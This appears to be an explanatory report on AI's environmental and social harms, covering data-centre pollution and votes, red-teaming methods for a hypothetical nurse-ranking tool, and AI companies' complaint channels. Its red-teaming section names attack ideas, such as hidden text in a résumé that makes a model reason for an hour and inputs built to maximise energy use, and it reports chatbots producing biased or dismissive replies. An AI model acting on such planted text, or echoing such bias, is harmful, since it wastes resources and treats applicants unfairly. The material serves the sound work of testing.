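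Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document each new model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers who don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used. This requirement appears in a list about how the model was developed, so it probably covers training and not everyday use. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) notes that researchers have meanwhile turned their attention from training to use.

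Developers give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but do not have to publish it. The Act does not require water figures, and it exempts many open-source models. Developers must also give information to companies that build on their models, but this need not include energy use. The maker of the ranking tool could therefore comply with the Act without knowing how much electricity a ranking uses.

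### From a model to a site

Air pollution, noise and water shortages depend on location, unlike the effect of greenhouse gases on the climate. Average energy or water use per prompt is therefore of little use to a town where someone wants to build a data centre. The town needs to know the site's peak power demand, its source of electricity and its water use in a dry summer.

Reducing one of these harms can increase another. Google says it will use air cooling at new data centres in places with severe water stress, but cooling without evaporation often takes more electricity. The effect on electricity bills is even harder to forecast. Ostrovsky cites a study which found that between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less than the national average in US states with many data centres, because a utility can spread its fixed costs over more sales. But if the utility has to build new power lines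 or plants, other customers may have to pay for them. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale electricity prices rose 76% in a year, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some analysts instead blame the grid operator's flawed demand forecasts.

### The turbines near Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, opened its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, after 122 days of work. The company powered it with gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. University of Tennessee researchers later found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, had spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived.

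xAI put turbines for a second data centre, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. It alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed and ran 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without the required air permits or the best available pollution controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The alleged emissions are more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*).

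To get an air permit, an operator forecasts its emissions before building, and the regulator uses that forecast to decide what limits and controls to impose. If the allegations are true, residents were breathing the exhaust before this process was complete. The number of turbines was also in dispute. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, July 2026) reported the higher number from regulators' emails. About 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black.

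Other residents complained about noise. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* describes a proposed class action by people in a Mississippi suburb who say the power plant has lowered their quality of life and the value of their homes. Akers's *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center* reports that neighbours of the Memphis site have also filed a federal class action.

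On 19 October 2026, a judge refused the US Justice Department's request to dismiss the NAACP's case against xAI. The department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). xAI also failed to have the case dismissed, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

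These rulings let the case continue, but they did not settle whether the company broke the law or give residents any remedy. By early November, more than a year had passed since the first disputed turbines arrived.

The site also affects forecasts for models from other companies, because Anthropic pays to use the Colossus data centres. CLEER's figure for emissions from on-site gas power is 640 grams per kWh, nearly twice the US grid average. A customer who assumes the grid average could underestimate the emissions of an agent task by almost half if the electricity comes from gas turbines.

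### Votes on data centres

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in 10 US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and favoured limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for certain developments.

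*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions concerns about electricity costs and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) highlights anger over bills and pollution. Measures like these are most likely to reach the ballot where people already object to a project, so the results don't measure national opinion. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

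A vote can stop a project before it causes harm, which a lawsuit over existing turbines cannot do. But most of the measures did not set a standard that a cleaner project could meet. Grove City, Ohio, came closer by requiring voter approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. If one site there handled the billion daily prompts in the example, its average power demand would be below the 20 MW threshold for chat alone, but almost four times the threshold if 1% of the prompts were at Hausfather's level.

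### Efficiency and claimed benefits

Google cut the energy used by its median prompt by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly by improving its models. The same trend can't be assumed for every AI system, because Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. Both findings can be true, since a company can answer ordinary prompts with smaller models while its most capable models use as much energy as before.

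Greater efficiency can also increase total energy use, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. If the energy per task halves and people run three times as many tasks, the total goes up by half. Hausfather notes that AI chips do about 150 times as much calculation per unit of energy as they did in 2016, yet AI's total energy use has kept growing. This does not prove that efficiency caused the growth, since people also use AI more because it can do more. Either way, a forecast that combines next year's efficiency with this year's number of tasks will probably be too low.

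Estimates of the overall damage depend on what they include. Ostrovsky calls AI's climate impact modest so far and cites a 2025 estimate that all data centres cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Joshi (2026) argues in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* that AI may already emit more over its life cycle than all international aviation. Joshi's comparison is broader and more recent, but life-cycle figures rest on weaker data, as Mistral's difficulty in estimating the impact of chip manufacture shows.

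Companies also argue that AI will reduce emissions elsewhere, for example by making heating or power grids more efficient. Eric Masanet, a sustainability researcher quoted in Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026), accepts that this could happen but says nobody knows whether the savings will be real or large enough. Many of them would come from specialised programs that manage energy systems, so they are a poor reason to discount the footprint of a chatbot. A fair account would also include the extra emissions that result from using AI for purposes such as finding more oil. Microsoft and Google leave these emissions out of their reports.

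### Red teaming for ecological harm

No published red-teaming exercise appears to have set out to test an AI system for ecological harm. The closest work is in computer security, where researchers have designed inputs that make a model use as much energy as possible. They mainly treat this as a way to slow down a service or run up its costs.

Such an exercise would not be hard to design. Testers could look for ordinary requests that send an agent into a long, pointless loop, and record the electricity it wastes. For the ranking tool, they could check whether hidden text in a résumé makes the model reason for an hour about one applicant. Eshra and colleagues' method for estimating the chance of extremely long replies could help show how rare such cases are.

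A red team in the older sense would also question the data centre plan. It could ask what the operator will do if the grid connection is two years late, and who lives downwind of the turbines.

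## Red teaming for social harms

Large AI companies routinely red-team their systems for social harms such as discrimination, abuse and dangerous advice, but red teaming for ecological harm barely exists. Testers can follow up a suspicion in conversation, so they may find a failure that a random sample of conversations would miss.

### Setting up the tests

Suppose the applicant-ranking tool has a chat window where recruiters can ask it to compare candidates or explain a ranking, and the developer worries about how it treats nurses who trained abroad.

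The red team starts by writing down one harm and the people who would suffer it. The harm should be specific enough to test, such as a hiring tool ranking nurses who trained abroad below equally qualified colleagues, or giving recruiters false reasons to reject them. "The tool is biased" is too vague. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's red team, likewise advises starting from the possible harm and working backwards to its causes.

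Next, the team recruits testers. Nurses who trained abroad know what recruiters have said to them, and recruiters know how they would use the tool. A specialist in nursing qualifications can tell whether the tool's statements about a diploma are true. The developer should pay all the testers and warn them about what they may read.

Each tester gets a realistic task, such as choosing 25 people to interview from 300 applicants in one afternoon. Most testers should play honest recruiters. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a user who did nothing to provoke it, yet most research assumes a hostile user. A few tasks can add pressures that recruiters face, such as a manager who complains about foreign accents.

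The testers run every task with two sets of résumés that differ only in where one nurse trained. They repeat both versions because the tool's answers vary, and shuffle the résumés because being at the top of the list can help a candidate. The conversations should also be long, because the tool might give a fair first answer and then, five messages later, agree with the recruiter that foreign nurses don't fit in.

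### Labels and disagreements

Two people who did not run a conversation read it separately and use written rules with examples to label it harmful, not harmful or unclear. The rules might let the tool advise a recruiter to check a nurse's registration, but only if it gives the same advice about every nurse.

The team then checks how well the labellers agree. Suppose both call 20 of 200 conversations harmful and 150 harmless, and they split on the other 30, with each calling 15 of those harmful. They agree on 85%, which sounds good. But each of them called 17.5% of the conversations harmful, and two people handing out labels at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

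κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With this result, the team should look at the 30 disputed conversations before reporting any totals.

Some disputes over labels come from an unclear rule, which the team can rewrite. Others depend on a fact, such as whether a degree from Manila meets the local standard, and the specialist can settle those. The hardest are disagreements about what counts as harm. One labeller may read "might need extra support settling in" as kind and another as a put-down. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people rated the same conversations as more harmful when the stereotype concerned their own group. A majority vote could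 therefore discard the view of the people at risk, so it is better to keep both labels and record who gave them.

Annotators are often unsure even when the rules are simple. In a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, annotators judged whether chatbots had broken rules such as not giving away the plot of a TV series. NIST (2025) lists 741 judgements on that question, of which 185 were "yes", 445 "no" and 111 (15%) "unable to determine".

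Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts, and heard that harm can be difficult to judge. Some model replies refuse a request and then answer it. Others contain dangerous-sounding instructions that would not work. One researcher could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in their home country differed from the law where the research took place.

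### Fixing the tool and testing again

The right fix depends on the cause. If the tool keeps calling a Philippine nursing degree a "certificate", the developer could add a list of equivalent qualifications. If it complies when recruiters make prejudiced requests, the developer may have to retrain the model or remove the chat window.

The red team then repeats the tasks that failed and adds new ones the developer has not seen, in case the fix works only for the wording of the old tasks. The team also looks for side effects. The tool might now favour nurses who trained abroad, much as the correction in Amsterdam reversed the bias there, or refuse to discuss foreign qualifications at all. NIST's pilot counted it as a failure when a chatbot withheld information it should have given. Microsoft tested and fixed its Phi-3 language models over several rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend this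 approach, though they warn that a fix can bring new risks.

### Why the attack success rate is not prevalence

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the harm. This is not the share of real conversations that will go wrong. The table illustrates the difference with invented figures for the ranking tool.

| Kind of conversation | Chance of a harmful reply | Share of the red team's tests | Share of real use |
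|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter voices a prejudice | 50% | 80% | 0.5% |
| The recruiter asks an ordinary question | 1% | 20% | 99.5% |

The attack success rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 40%. The prevalence is 0.005 × 50% + 0.995 × 1%, or about 1.2%. The two results differ only because the same tool is given a different mix of conversations.

For the same reason, a falling success rate does not prove that a system has improved. If the red team split its next round evenly between the two kinds of conversation, the rate would drop to about 26% without any change to the tool. The rate can also understate the prevalence of failures, because a team that never tries some everyday task will miss the failures that occur in it. To estimate prevalence, the developer needs a sample of real use, as in deployment simulation.

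### Who does the testing

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by type of tester (from specialist red teamers and experts in a field to crowdworkers and the general public) and by number of testers (from fewer than 100 to 1,000 or more). The table compares four broad approaches. In participatory red teaming, the testers are people the harm would affect.

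| Approach | Cost | What it covers well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | High per person, but teams are small | Specialised harms, such as wrong medical advice, and weaknesses in a whole product | Ordinary habits of use, and insults that outsiders don't recognise |
| Public | Recruitment, a testing platform and a lot of labelling | Many kinds of people, languages and uses | Harms that need expert knowledge, and the experience of people who don't volunteer |
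| Participatory | Fair pay, screening and psychological support | Subtle stereotypes and realistic situations for one group | Harms to other groups, and small gaps that show up only in statistics |
| Automated | Low per conversation, once the program works | Huge numbers of variations | Harms that nobody has defined, and anything that depends heavily on context |

Participatory testing can be inexpensive. Kim and colleagues paid 20 testers $38 each for a session of two to two and a half hours. That comes to $760, or about $9 per attempt, excluding the cost of the staff who looked after the testers.

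Automation saves the most money on labelling. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. A language model can label them, but another practitioner had seen an AI judge give the same prompt different scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that AI judges work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

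Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones they had, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their work.

People and programs can also share the job. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a tool in which the tester invents a persona and the program rewrites prompts to match it. In the study, 11 industry practitioners first rewrote prompts without the tool, then tried automated suggestions based on risk categories, and finally used the personas for about half an hour. For the ranking tool, a persona might be a tired recruiter at a rural hospital. This persona can help produce more test questions, but real recruiters still have to judge whether the questions are realistic.

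### Microsoft's eight lessons

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work:

1. Start from what the system can do and where people will use it.
2. Simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones.
3. Red teaming can find new kinds of harm, which benchmarks cannot.
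4. Automation lets a team test much more.
5. People still have to judge expertise, culture and emotional effect.
6. Social harms are widespread but hard to measure.
7. Language models make old security problems worse and add new ones.
8. The work of securing a system never ends.

The sixth lesson matters most here. A security flaw usually works the same way every time, and engineers can explain it. But when a prompt produces a sexist picture, the red team may not know how often that prompt or a similar one will produce another, why the model produced it, or whether everyone would call the picture harmful.

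In one operation, the team tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without stating anyone's gender, sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Repeating a prompt gives a rough estimate of its failure rate, although the true rate could still be as high as about 6% even if none of the 50 results showed a failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the pictures but no totals, so other researchers cannot tell how strong the bias was.

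In another operation, testers played users in distress, including someone grieving and someone thinking of self-harm. Microsoft is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests, with examples of acceptable and risky replies. This is a good use of experts, because an ordinary labeller could easily mistake a warm reply for a safe one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw their lessons from long experience. They do not compare products that went through red teaming with products that did not, so the paper cannot show how much harm the team prevented. It is a much better guide to what testers run into.

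### Public exercises since DEF CON

Public red teaming became widely known in 2023, when the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. Later events have been more structured. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run in late 2024. Several of the paper's authors work at Humane Intelligence, so they are describing their own events.

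*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports on a NIST pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. Any US resident aged 18 or over could take part, and 457 people enrolled in the red-teaming exercise, which ran online in September and October. Red teamers tried to make chatbots reveal TV spoilers, suggest food that broke a user's dietary rules, or invent travel facts. NIST chose these tasks as safe substitutes for more serious failures. Suggesting a forbidden food, for instance, stood in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias.

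The substitution makes labelling easier, because anyone can check whether a recipe contains nuts. But it leaves out much of what is difficult about bias, where reasonable people may disagree about whether a remark on a nurse's accent is an insult.

NIST also had ordinary users try the chatbots without attacking them, and ran a short list of fixed prompts. The table gives NIST's example scores for validity and reliability, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. Each row covers a different application and task, so scores are comparable only within a row.

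| Task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Asking about TV without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Only the trip planner scored worst under red teaming. Annotators' labels for the TV chatbot were similar for red teaming and ordinary use, but ordinary users rated it worse in their questionnaire than red teamers did in theirs. The meal planner scored worst on the fixed prompts, though there were only eight of them. These are small pilot samples, and the score measures more than harm, but the results suggest that a red team's result may not be the worst case.

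The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, at a security conference on 24–26 October. The testers worked in two teams on office software from four companies and looked for six categories of risk. They also judged whether the NIST list that supplied the categories was useful for this kind of work. Choosing top scorers makes sense for finding many failures quickly, but it favours people who are good at breaking rules, who may not be the people a harm would affect.

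The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. People took part in person and online. Kennedy and colleagues report that the exercise produced data for new benchmarks, but they don't report how many failures the testers found.

There is a good case for testing in several languages. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked a model whether long phone use harms eyesight. It gave a harsh, sarcastic warning in English, but in Chinese it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Microsoft got a more reassuring result with its Phi-3.5 models. Although their safety training was only in English, their tendency to refuse harmful requests carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The two results may differ because refusals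 transfer between languages more easily than good judgement about everyday questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that languages with less training data need more study.

### Testers who are targets of the stereotype

Kim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. South Koreans often look down on these universities and call them *jibangdae*, and graduates face the stereotype in job interviews and dating. The researchers warned applicants about offensive content and turned away seven people whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested a higher risk.

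After a 20-minute introduction, each tester spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce harmful content about such graduates. Testers chose which chatbot to use, and most picked ChatGPT. They drew on their own lives for scenarios. For example, a private tutor based one on hearing that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities.

The testers made 82 attempts, averaging 6.7 exchanges each. They judged 52 successful (63%), 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. The most common problem they marked in the replies, with 35 instances, was assuming that regional graduates were inferior. In 27 instances, a reply described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it, and in 17 the chatbot added a prejudice that the tester had not supplied. A simple filter for insults would probably miss many of these, especially friendly advice to work harder and overcome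 the stigma.

The 63% is an attack success rate, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots insult regional graduates in normal use. The testers also judged their own attempts. The study didn't have outsiders do the same task, so it is not evidence that insiders find more. It does show that people without technical training can find detailed, believable examples in under an hour.

The work sharply increased the testers' distress and negative emotions, with effect sizes of about 1, which researchers usually call large. They became more conscious of the stigma (0.71), and their esteem for their group fell (0.47), though that fall was only just statistically significant. Their individual self-esteem and positive feelings did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support.

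One tester said of the chatbot's replies that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from what so many people had written. Testing could also hurt people who never got a harmful reply. One such tester felt ashamed of having spent the session trying to make the chatbot call people like them inferior.

Many testers found the work worthwhile despite the distress. Fourteen wanted more time, and most were willing to take part again. Some felt proud of helping to protect other people from the same treatment. The researchers did not follow anyone long enough to learn whether the distress lasted. Without a comparison group, they also could not separate the effect of reading offensive text about one's own group from that of reading offensive text in general.

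Kim and colleagues paid testers in full even if they stopped early, had researchers trained in counselling psychology watch for distress, and offered a meditation break, a debriefing and free counselling. They suggest that future exercises also count a good reply as a success, so that testers are not only trying to elicit insults. That seems sensible for the ranking tool too, because the developer needs examples of fair explanations to copy.

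Company testers may get far less protection. Most organisations in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological support. One woman said her company had gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom managers considered less likely to quit. A developer could reduce the burden on nurses by having them design the tasks and judge the replies while other people run the worst conversations. But those conversations would lack the follow-up questions that Kim and colleagues' testers often knew to ask from their own experience.

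### What testing the model leaves out

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on the model and so miss harms that arise from how people and institutions use it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviews with 22 practitioners support part of this criticism. Nineteen tested only single messages, not conversations. Twenty treated red teaming as a search for prompts that work, and they often did not ask who would be at risk. None had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming.

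Fifteen of the 22 practitioners were PhD students, so the results apply more to academic research than to company teams. But researchers' choices carry over into other people's work. Ten of the practitioners reused existing collections of prompts, usually along with their definitions of harm. One collection had more than 100 harmful actions, many of them the same action reworded. Testing with single messages also misses some vulnerabilities. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research that found certain models 71% more vulnerable after five exchanges in English.

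Microsoft's team avoids some of these problems by testing whole products, including the databases and other software around a model. But a hospital is a larger system than the product it uses, and the ranking model could treat every nurse fairly while the recruiter reads only the top 25 résumés and nobody answers complaints. If 40 hospitals use the same tool, a nurse it misjudges may lose 40 chances at a job, which no single hospital's tests would show.

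Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at seven stages of a system's life. The table applies their stages to the ranking tool.

| Stage | A question the red team could ask |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does the hospital need a ranking at all, or does it need another recruiter? |
| Design | What will make a recruiter look beyond the top 25? |
| Data | Did past recruiters reject good nurses because of where they trained? |
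| Development | Could an update from another supplier change how the tool reads a diploma? |
| Deployment | What happens if 3,000 people apply instead of 300? |
| Maintenance | Who would notice that fewer nurses who trained abroad were getting interviews? |
| Retirement | Will old scores follow applicants into the next system? |

The first question is the one Amsterdam's Participation Council raised about Smart Check. The later questions overlap with ordinary good management, and a red team that tried to cover everything could end up testing nothing thoroughly. Majumdar and colleagues propose a framework but do not test it, and they acknowledge that it would take a lot of coordination. It seems reasonable to question the plan in the early stages and leave most hands-on testing until there is something to test.

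Harms that develop over time need another method. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends field testing, in which researchers watch people use a system over several sessions, for days or weeks. Red teaming would find possible failures, and field testing would show to what extent they occur in regular use. NIST expects such tests to reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" a system helps or harms people. A field test could show recruiters trusting the system's ranking of applicants more each week and reading fewer résumés. Because it lasts only days or weeks, someone would still have to track after release what years of rejection do to a nurse's career.

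### Who can delay a release

Microsoft's red team finds problems, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. This division helps keep the testers independent, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not mention any power the red team has to hold back a product. Majumdar and colleagues say that an organisation need not address every risk its red team finds. That is reasonable, since some findings are trivial, but it leaves open who decides which ones can wait.

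In interviews by Ren and colleagues, eleven participants said that red teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and a missed deadline. One tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win. In another project, managers liked some of the testers' fake disaster reports and considered using them for publicity. When the testers later broke into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors, the managers became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

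Other companies did only what regulators would check. Some testers worked from lists of banned words, one with four or five thousand entries. An engineer at an online shopping company said the firm aimed to be the "second least" compliant, because regulators would go after the worst one. Ren and colleagues also found that testers who work closely with the developers learn how they built the defences, and tend to attack where the developers expect it.

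The participants were mostly young men, more than half had under a year's experience, and some worked at universities. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common such pressure is, in China or elsewhere. But in any company, acting on bad results is more expensive when testing happens late, so the problem is probably not confined to these companies.

An outside rule can give red-teaming findings more weight. One participant tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up, and it could not go on sale in Apple's App Store until its early results improved enough to meet the store's requirements. Public exercises cannot block a release in this way, because companies volunteer their systems and decide what to do with the results. Independent researchers can also lose access to the model. A practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had banned their laboratory from its service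 because the red-teaming work broke the terms of use.

The developer of the ranking tool could decide before testing which results would stop the release. For example, it might hold the tool back if the tool still gives false information about a foreign qualification after the fix. Schwartz and colleagues list such go/no-go decisions among the uses of red teaming. Someone who is not responsible for the launch date should sign the decision, and anyone who overrules it should have to give reasons in writing. Testing also has to start early enough that delaying the release is still practical.

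Before it buys the tool, a hospital can also ask to see the findings, the fixes and the results of the second round, and refuse to switch on the ranking until it has them. A small hospital may not succeed, but a national health service that buys for hundreds of hospitals probably could.

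## Complaint channels run by AI companies

Even a hospital that tests the ranking tool before buying it will misjudge some applicants, and those applicants need somewhere to complain. The developer and the hospital can each run a complaint channel. They hold the records and can correct the system, so they are well placed to fix mistakes quickly, but they also have a reason to decide that there was no mistake.

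### Five ways to report a problem

AI companies take reports in several ways, but most of these do not lead to a remedy for someone the system has harmed.

| Route | Who it is for | What the person gets if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | Users who want to flag a bad answer | Usually nothing, though the company may improve the model |
| Account appeal | Users whose account the company has restricted | The account back |
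| Flaw report | Researchers and others who find a repeatable fault | A fix, and sometimes credit or payment |
| Whistleblowing policy | Staff who see misconduct or danger | An investigation and protection from retaliation |
| Grievance channel | Anyone the system has harmed | A decision with reasons and, if the complaint is right, a remedy |

Only a grievance channel would be much use to the nurse who trained abroad, whom the tool ranked 80th. She has no account with the developer and never saw an answer she could mark as bad. She doesn't know enough about the model to write a flaw report, and she works for neither organisation.

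### The eight criteria of Guiding Principle 31

The UN Guiding Principles list eight criteria for an effective grievance channel. These criteria came out of five pilot projects described in Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* (2011). The UN's human rights office, OHCHR (2021), later suggested practices for meeting each one. The table restates the criteria as checks for the ranking tool.

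| Criterion | Meaning | A check for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust the channel, and someone answers for its fairness | Can the people who decide complaints overrule the product team? |
| Accessible | People know about it and get help to use it | Can an applicant without an account file for free, in their own language? |
| Predictable | Each stage has a known procedure and time frame | Does the company publish how long a reply takes? |
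| Equitable | People have the information and advice they need to take part fairly | Can the applicant see the evidence and comment before the decision? |
| Transparent | The company reports progress to the complainant and results to the public | Does it publish the number of complaints, rejections and outcomes? |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes and remedies respect human rights | Can the channel grant a real remedy, such as a new assessment? |
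| A source of learning | Complaints help prevent further harm | Can the company name a change that it made because of complaints? |
| Built on dialogue | The company consults the people who will use the channel and talks to complainants | Did job applicants help design it? |

Outsiders can check some qualities of a company's complaint channel by filing a complaint, timing the reply and looking for published results. Legitimacy is harder to check because it depends on budgets and reporting lines inside the company.

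Small design choices can shut people out. OHCHR advises companies not to make complainants say which right has been violated, and to set deadlines that allow for harms people discover late. The nurse may suspect the software only after a year of rejections, so a deadline of 30 days after each rejection would exclude most of her complaints.

### Following the nurse's complaint

The process starts with notice. The rejection email has to include the fact that software ranked the nurse's application and where she can object. Without this information, she will probably never complain.

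Next, she files the complaint. She should be able to write that she has fifteen years' experience and heard back within an hour, without having to prove discrimination. She should then get an acknowledgement with a case number and a date by which she will hear more. Without these, she cannot follow up on the complaint or show that she made it.

Staff then sort the complaints by urgency. It makes sense to put threats to life first, but the nurse's complaint is also urgent, because the hospital will hold its interviews in ten days. If staff sort by severity alone, they may reach her complaint after the hospital has filled the job.

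The investigator needs the résumé, the score, the version of the model that produced it, and a record of whether the recruiter opened the application. The developer probably has the score and the version, and the hospital has the recruiter's record. This is an easy place for the complaint to disappear. The developer can reply that the hospital makes the hiring decisions, and the hospital can reply that it did not build the software and cannot explain the score. Both statements may be true, and the nurse still has no answer. (Workday's position that its technology makes no hiring decisions would send an applicant back to the employer in the same way.)

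The hospital can prevent this before it switches the tool on, with a contract that names one organisation to receive complaints, requires the other to forward any it receives, and gives the developer a deadline for supplying records.

A person then reviews the application. The reviewer should understand nursing qualifications and read the résumé before seeing the score, because someone who sees "80th" first may well find reasons to justify it. The reviewer also needs the power to overrule the tool.

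If the tool misread the diploma and the interviews have not yet taken place, the hospital can invite her to one. If they have, it could apologise, guarantee her an interview for the next suitable job or compensate her for the lost chance. If she disagrees with the outcome, she should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision.

Finally, the developer corrects how the tool reads the diploma, tests the fix and looks for other nurses the tool misjudged for the same reason. This step could help far more people than the original remedy, but it is easy to skip because the case already looks closed.

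Small losses at each step can remove most complaints. If each of eight steps lost one complaint in five, only about 17% would get through all of them.

### What users and non-users can do

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users tap the thumbs-down button under an answer and report a "Safety or Legal concern". People can also report a conversation shared by link, and according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* they don't have to sign in. OpenAI's *Report Content* web form takes reports of material that may break the law or the company's policies. These routes could help someone who finds an abusive text about themselves, but the nurse has no text to report.

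People who use the form should get a message confirming receipt. If OpenAI acts on the report, it notifies the owner of the content. It also tells the person who reported it, "as appropriate", according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. The company does not mention any remedy for that person, such as compensation.

OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act*, last updated in July 2026, says the company aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints from people in the UK within 10 business days, although complex ones may take longer. It also says OpenAI follows up only if it needs more information or has some to share. A published target is better than none, but someone who hears nothing after three weeks cannot tell whether OpenAI has rejected the report, lost it or not yet read it.

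OpenAI's official contact point for users in the EU is an AI chat on its help site, though they can also phone. OpenAI asks people to write in English, and it answers in English if they don't. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU. Many of them will therefore have to complain in a second language. The company has until January 2027 to meet the EU's stricter rules for very large search engines, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

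Account holders get a clearer promise. Users can appeal an OpenAI account deactivation through a link in the notification email or through a form, and OpenAI reverses the deactivation if the appeal succeeds. Anthropic also has an appeal form, but users must log in with the banned account to reach it. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives no deadline and warns that replies are taking longer than normal.

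Companies understandably started with complaints about accounts, because restoring an account costs little and is entirely within their control. As a result, a paying customer can get a wrong decision reversed, but someone harmed by a system they never used has no comparable recourse.

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* gives users an email address for reporting safety problems, and non-users could presumably write to it too. But if the ranking tool runs on Anthropic's or OpenAI's model, the nurse will probably never learn which one, and the model's maker could send her back to the tool's developer. Three organisations would then be involved, each with a reason to say another is responsible.

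Google receives huge numbers of complaints through YouTube, as does Meta through Facebook and Instagram. Those systems let people contest decisions about posts and accounts, so they would not help a rejected applicant either.

### Reports from researchers and staff

Researchers can find faults that no single applicant could prove. A good flaw report on the ranking tool would give the version tested, two résumés that differ only in the name of the diploma, and the score each received, so that the developer could reproduce the fault in minutes.

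Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI companies are far behind the software security field in handling such reports. They propose three changes:

1. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that companies can reproduce and sort flaws more easily.
2. Companies would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, not just security holes, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
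3. A shared system would pass each report to everyone whom the flaw may affect.

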